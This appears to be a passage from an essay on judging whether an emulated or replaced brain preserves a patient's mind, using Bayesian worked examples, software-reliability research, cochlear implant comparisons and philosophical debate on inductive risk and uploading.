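Before agreeing to the operation, a patient might want a single figure for the chance that it will preserve his mind. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can supply one if somebody lists the possible outcomes and judges how likely each was at the start. For any two of them, the rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, as in the example of the fitted device:

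odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

### Three explanations of a perfect score

Suppose a clinic considers three possibilities. The replacement may be faithful, working as the original did and having the same experience. It may have a rare change that makes it respond wrongly in one situation out of 1,000. Or it may have missing experience, matching the original in function but experiencing nothing. The clinic starts with illustrative probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent.

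The replacement then passes 3,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the situations the patient might meet. A faithful replacement is certain to pass them all, provided the clinic accepts any response within the original's normal variation. A replacement with a rare change has a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, of passing them all. A replacement with missing experience is also certain to pass, because it does whatever a faithful one would do.

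| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of passing all 3,000 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Rare change | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Missing experience | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.62. The odds that the replacement is faithful rather than rarely wrong were 5 to 4 and are now about 25 to 1. The odds that it is faithful rather than without experience are still 5 to 1, because it would pass every test under either hypothesis. The probability that experience is missing has risen from 10 to 16 per cent, because the rarely wrong hypothesis has lost most of its probability to the other two. A million more passes would bring the probabilities of a faithful replacement and of missing experience to 83 and 17 per cent, where they would stay.

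The result therefore depends heavily on the starting figures. Suppose one of the patient's sons starts with a 1 per cent probability that experience is missing and the other starts with 60 per cent, but both use the clinic's ratio of faithful copies to rarely wrong ones. If both read the file correctly, then after the same 3,000 passes the first son should be 95 per cent confident that the replacement is faithful, and the second 27 per cent.

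### A change outside the battery

The calculation assumed that the tests could include any situation in the patient's life. A real set of tests leaves some out, as it did for the patient who lost their Greek and was never tested on it.

Suppose the clinic adds this untested change to its list with a probability of 10 per cent and reduces the other three probabilities proportionally. After 3,000 passes, the probability that the replacement is faithful is 68 per cent, instead of 81. The untested change has a probability of 15 per cent, missing experience 14 and the rare change 3. The odds of a faithful replacement against one with the untested change are still 4.5 to 1, as they were before the tests.

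One conversation in Greek would change the odds a great deal, but somebody would first have to think of testing Greek. No conversation in any language would reveal missing experience. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses on the list, so a clinic that left out a real possibility would get too high a probability that the mind is unchanged, with no sign of a mistake.

### Tests that fail together

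Three thousand passes are also weaker evidence if the tests tend to succeed or fail together. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model with two settings, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure is followed by another. If that chance is 90 per cent, failures come in runs of about ten, with long stretches of success in between. A replacement with the rare change would then pass all 3,000 tests about 74 per cent of the time, as often as it would pass 300 independent tests.

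| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Rare change passes all 3,000 | Faithful | Rare change | Missing experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent tests) | 5% | 81% | 3% | 16% |
| 80% | 55% | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| 90% | 74% | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

In the last row, the replacement either passes every test or fails every test, so the clinic learns as much from one test as from 3,000. Salako and Zhao note that an unreliable system can keep passing tests because they are easier than real use or nobody recognises the wrong answers.

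They apply the model to the safety system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which had a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Their assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that failures cluster. As passes accumulate, the confidence she can justify on the most pessimistic reading of her beliefs rises, then falls towards zero. She expects any real system to fail occasionally, so a very long perfect record starts to suggest that the tests cannot catch failures. This result depends on her ruling out a system that never fails. Preliminary work by Salako and Zhao suggests that the problem shrinks considerably if she allows for one. The clinic's list does include a faithful replacement that always passes, so further passes could stop raising the clinic's confidence but would not lower it.

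### What would help more than another thousand passes

Five other measures could do more about rare and untested changes. The order below is a rough judgement of their usefulness.

| Measure | Effect on a rare change | Effect on an untested change |
|---|---|---|
| Running original and replacement in parallel | Exposes it when the situation arises | The same |
| Tests designed to expose a difference | Expose it quickly if somebody suspects it | The same |
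| Control of the copying process | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |
| Reversible replacement, one part at a time | Shows which part is at fault | Helps only if the tests change too |
| Record of earlier copies | As good as the checks on those copies | The same |

None of the five measures can distinguish a faithful replacement from one with missing experience, because the two match in everything the measures examine. A person's estimate of how likely each one is will change only if they find a reason to prefer one theory of experience to another.

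### An implant in one ear

Some people with cochlear implants already hear through an original and a replacement at the same time. The implant bypasses damaged cells in the ear and stimulates the hearing nerve with electric pulses. *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech* explains that patients who lost their hearing in adulthood used to have only their memories to compare the implant's sound with. Surgeons now also fit implants in people who are deaf in one ear and hear normally with the other, and these patients can compare the two ears directly.

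Before that, researchers used programs called vocoders to give people with normal hearing an idea of how an implant sounds. According to *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients*, people listening through a vocoder with fewer than eight channels understand about as much speech as implant patients do, though the two groups may make different errors. Patients with one normal ear rated two common kinds of vocoder only 1.7 and 2.9 out of 10 for similarity to their implants. A clinic that tested only how many words people understood would have accepted the vocoder as a good copy.

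*Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants* describes matching sessions in which a patient hears clear speech through the implant and an altered version in the normal ear. A moderator adjusts the altered version until the patient accepts it as a match. In *Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant*, Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2024) report ten patients who rated their final matches between 9.5 and 10. All ten had electrodes of the same length and the same company's signal processing. Yet some matches needed a narrow range of frequencies and a smeared sound, while others needed a wide range and no smearing. The same kind of device evidently sounded different to different patients, and only a comparison within each patient could have shown this.

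In these patients, one brain receives sound from both ears and can compare them. When the replacement is a whole brain, nobody can make that comparison, so the clinic has to feed the same signals to the original and the replacement and compare what they do, as the hospital does in Egan's story. This method is especially valuable because the original supplies the right response to every situation, including those where no judge could have graded the response.

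The comparison can mislead in two ways. If engineers keep correcting the replacement during the run, its agreement with the brain shows only that the corrections work. And because brains are noisy, even a faithful replacement will sometimes differ from the original. The clinic should therefore start several runs of the emulation from one saved state, measure how far they drift apart, and compare that with how far the emulation drifts from the brain. A month of running the two in parallel would also include few emergencies and might not include any use of Greek.

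### Questions on which two models disagree

Tests designed to find a particular change can make up for some of this. If each question has an even chance of exposing the change when it is present, ten questions will all miss it about once in 1,000 times. By comparison, 3,000 random tests miss the rare change about once in 20 times.

A computer can help find these questions. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes a method that gradually alters an image of random noise until two models of human vision disagree about what it shows. People then say what they see in the image. At least one model must be wrong, and the people's answers help show which.

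*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compares how well six neural networks predict how different two faces will look to people. The networks had the same design but were trained on different material. Pairs of faces chosen at random did not single out a best network. Neither did pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences, although people judged those pairs very consistently. On pairs chosen because the networks disagreed about them, one network clearly did better than the rest. It had been trained to look at computer-generated faces and work out the settings that produced them.

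A clinic could do something similar by building a second emulation with a suspected fault. It could search for situations in which the two emulations respond differently, then present them to the patient before the operation. The method compares only models that somebody has built, so it will miss any fault they share. It may also find situations too strange to occur in anyone's life, where a wrong response might not matter. The face study uses such results to choose between models, not to measure how good the chosen one is.

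### Controlling how the copy is made

Drug manufacturers have a similar problem, because they cannot test every tablet when testing destroys it. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Industry*, testing the finished product cannot adequately assure its quality, so the manufacturer must also control each step of the process. A clinic following this approach would measure how often its scanner misses a connection, set limits for every stage and reject any scan that exceeded them.

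Such controls can reduce the chance of faults in situations that nobody will ever test. In the example with four hypotheses, suppose better controls make both the rare change and the untested change a tenth as likely, and leave the 5 to 1 odds on experience unchanged. After the same 3,000 passes, the probability that the replacement is faithful is 82 per cent instead of 68. But a clinic may follow its procedure perfectly and still copy too little. If the procedure leaves out some of the chemistry inside neurons, every scan will fall within the set limits and every patient will have the same fault.

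### Putting the original part back

Surgeons might replace one brain region at a time with a chip and keep the removed tissue alive. If the patient's arithmetic gets worse after the seventh operation, the seventh chip is the likely cause. If his arithmetic recovers when they put the tissue back, coincidence is much less likely.

Small losses could still accumulate. On a test where a patient's score can vary by 13 points even when he is unchanged, ten chips that each lowered his score by 2 points would lower it by 20 in total, though each drop would be too small to notice. The clinic should therefore always compare him with his condition before the first operation. Tissue may also deteriorate in storage, so putting it back could create a new fault.

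Restoring a patient's original tissue would not help him find out whether an implant had been working without conscious thought. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) imagines a trial like Schneider's chip test, in which an implant takes over arithmetic and surgeons preserve the tissue they removed. They ask the patient to multiply 5 by 5 and say whether it feels different. Agar doubts that he would notice anything, even if the implant involved no conscious thought, because he would still be aware of the answer arriving. If he added five 5s instead, the implant could send him each subtotal. Agar compares him to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies forgotten names, except that the implant patient doesn't know he has an assistant. After the tissue was restored, he would remember multiplying in the ordinary way, because that is what he believed he was doing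 while the implant was working.

Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection to the chip test also applies here, and they extend it to philosophers who think that people cannot be wrong about their own experience. If nobody can examine an experience without having it, someone who doubts that silicon can support experience should also doubt that a partly silicon patient is examining anything.

### What earlier patients can add

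*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers how airliners can go into service when so little testing is possible beforehand. Aircraft of the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, but there might be only about a thousand test flights before certification. Those tests need only justify confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for driverless cars that works the same way, with each stage of safe driving supporting a cautious prediction about the next.

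A clinic could likewise begin with a few patients. The more the next patient resembles them, the more evidence their results would provide about him. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves to an area with fewer adverse situations. After 200 scenarios there without a failure, a cautious assessor can be 84 per cent confident in the car. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises this only to about 90 per cent, and a longer record there would add very little. Her initial beliefs, including how she thought the two areas compared, set this limit.

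People also notice when an airliner crashes, but a hidden change in a patient may go unnoticed for years. A thousand contented patients who passed the same battery would therefore add little evidence beyond their test results. They may also all have the same fault, caused by one type of scanner. The clinic would learn far more from twenty patients whose copies it had checked in parallel with their brains. If those checks seldom found a rare change, the clinic could lower its starting figure of 40 per cent for the next patient.

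The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploaded people to convince others that they are conscious by making them laugh and cry, and by getting angry with anyone who doubts it. Agar replies that Searle, who denies that computers can think, would expect the same behaviour, so the millionth uploaded person would add no more evidence than the first.

### When the evidence is strong enough

No experiment completely proves a hypothesis, so someone has to decide when the evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5 per cent.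 A clinic that used the same level for an ear implant and a whole-brain replacement would be ignoring how much more patients could lose from the replacement.

Scientists can leave some decisions to others by reporting only the probability. If the clinic reports 81 per cent, a dying patient and a healthy one can make different decisions, whereas if it declares the operation safe, it has decided for both. Rudner objected that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value, but this seems too quick because the patients can still decide for themselves. The clinic cannot leave every such judgement to them, though. It has to choose whether to treat the tests as independent, and in the example that choice could move the figure from 81 to 56 per cent. *Inductive Risk* quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argued in a 2009 version of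 Rudner's argument that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error when they set their standards of proof.

If the operation destroys the brain, the risk is worth taking when the odds of success are greater than L/G, where L is what the patient would lose if it fails and G is what he would gain if it succeeds. A woman with one year to live who would gain twenty needs odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5 per cent. A healthy man who would lose sixty years, and who values the benefits of uploading as much as ten more years of life, needs odds of 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. If the probability of success is 81 per cent, the woman should accept but the man should refuse. He should still refuse if the upload passed a million more tests, because the odds that it has experiences would never rise above 5 to 1.

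Agar thinks that most people who ever have the choice to upload will be in this man's position. They will probably have medicine that lets them live for a very long time and mental enhancements that leave the brain in place, so they will have more to lose and less to gain than people today. He concludes that someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think would be irrational to upload unless terminally ill, and he believes that an even smaller doubt would be enough. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so his conclusion holds only if the loss is more than four times the gain.

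In *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy replies to Agar that people cannot live by a rule against doing anything that might kill them, because too many ordinary actions carry some risk of death. This objection defeats the strongest version of Agar's claim, that anyone less than certain should refuse, but not the comparison of odds, which allows people to cross the road because the risk is tiny. Agar accepts that a tiny probability of failure might not justify refusing.

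If the scan leaves the brain unharmed, a failed copy harms the patient much less. The clinic could reasonably start an emulation on evidence far too weak to justify destroying a brain, then use the living original to improve that evidence. It could ask him new questions, test him and the copy side by side, and look for changes that its original tests didn't cover. Mistakes would still matter, because a faulty copy might be conscious and suffer from the fault. Agar opposes these copies too, but mainly because he doubts that people could live on stable terms with machines whose powers kept growing.

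A clinic might also remove the brain, preserve it and promise to put it back if something went wrong. Whether it could keep that promise would depend on how well the brain was preserved. By the time a fault appeared, the replacement might have lived for a year and formed memories that the original brain lacked. Egan's narrator thought of his own correction as murder. If the replacement were conscious, the clinic would be ending its life to restore the earlier one, so the clinic and the patient should agree beforehand how serious a fault would justify doing so.
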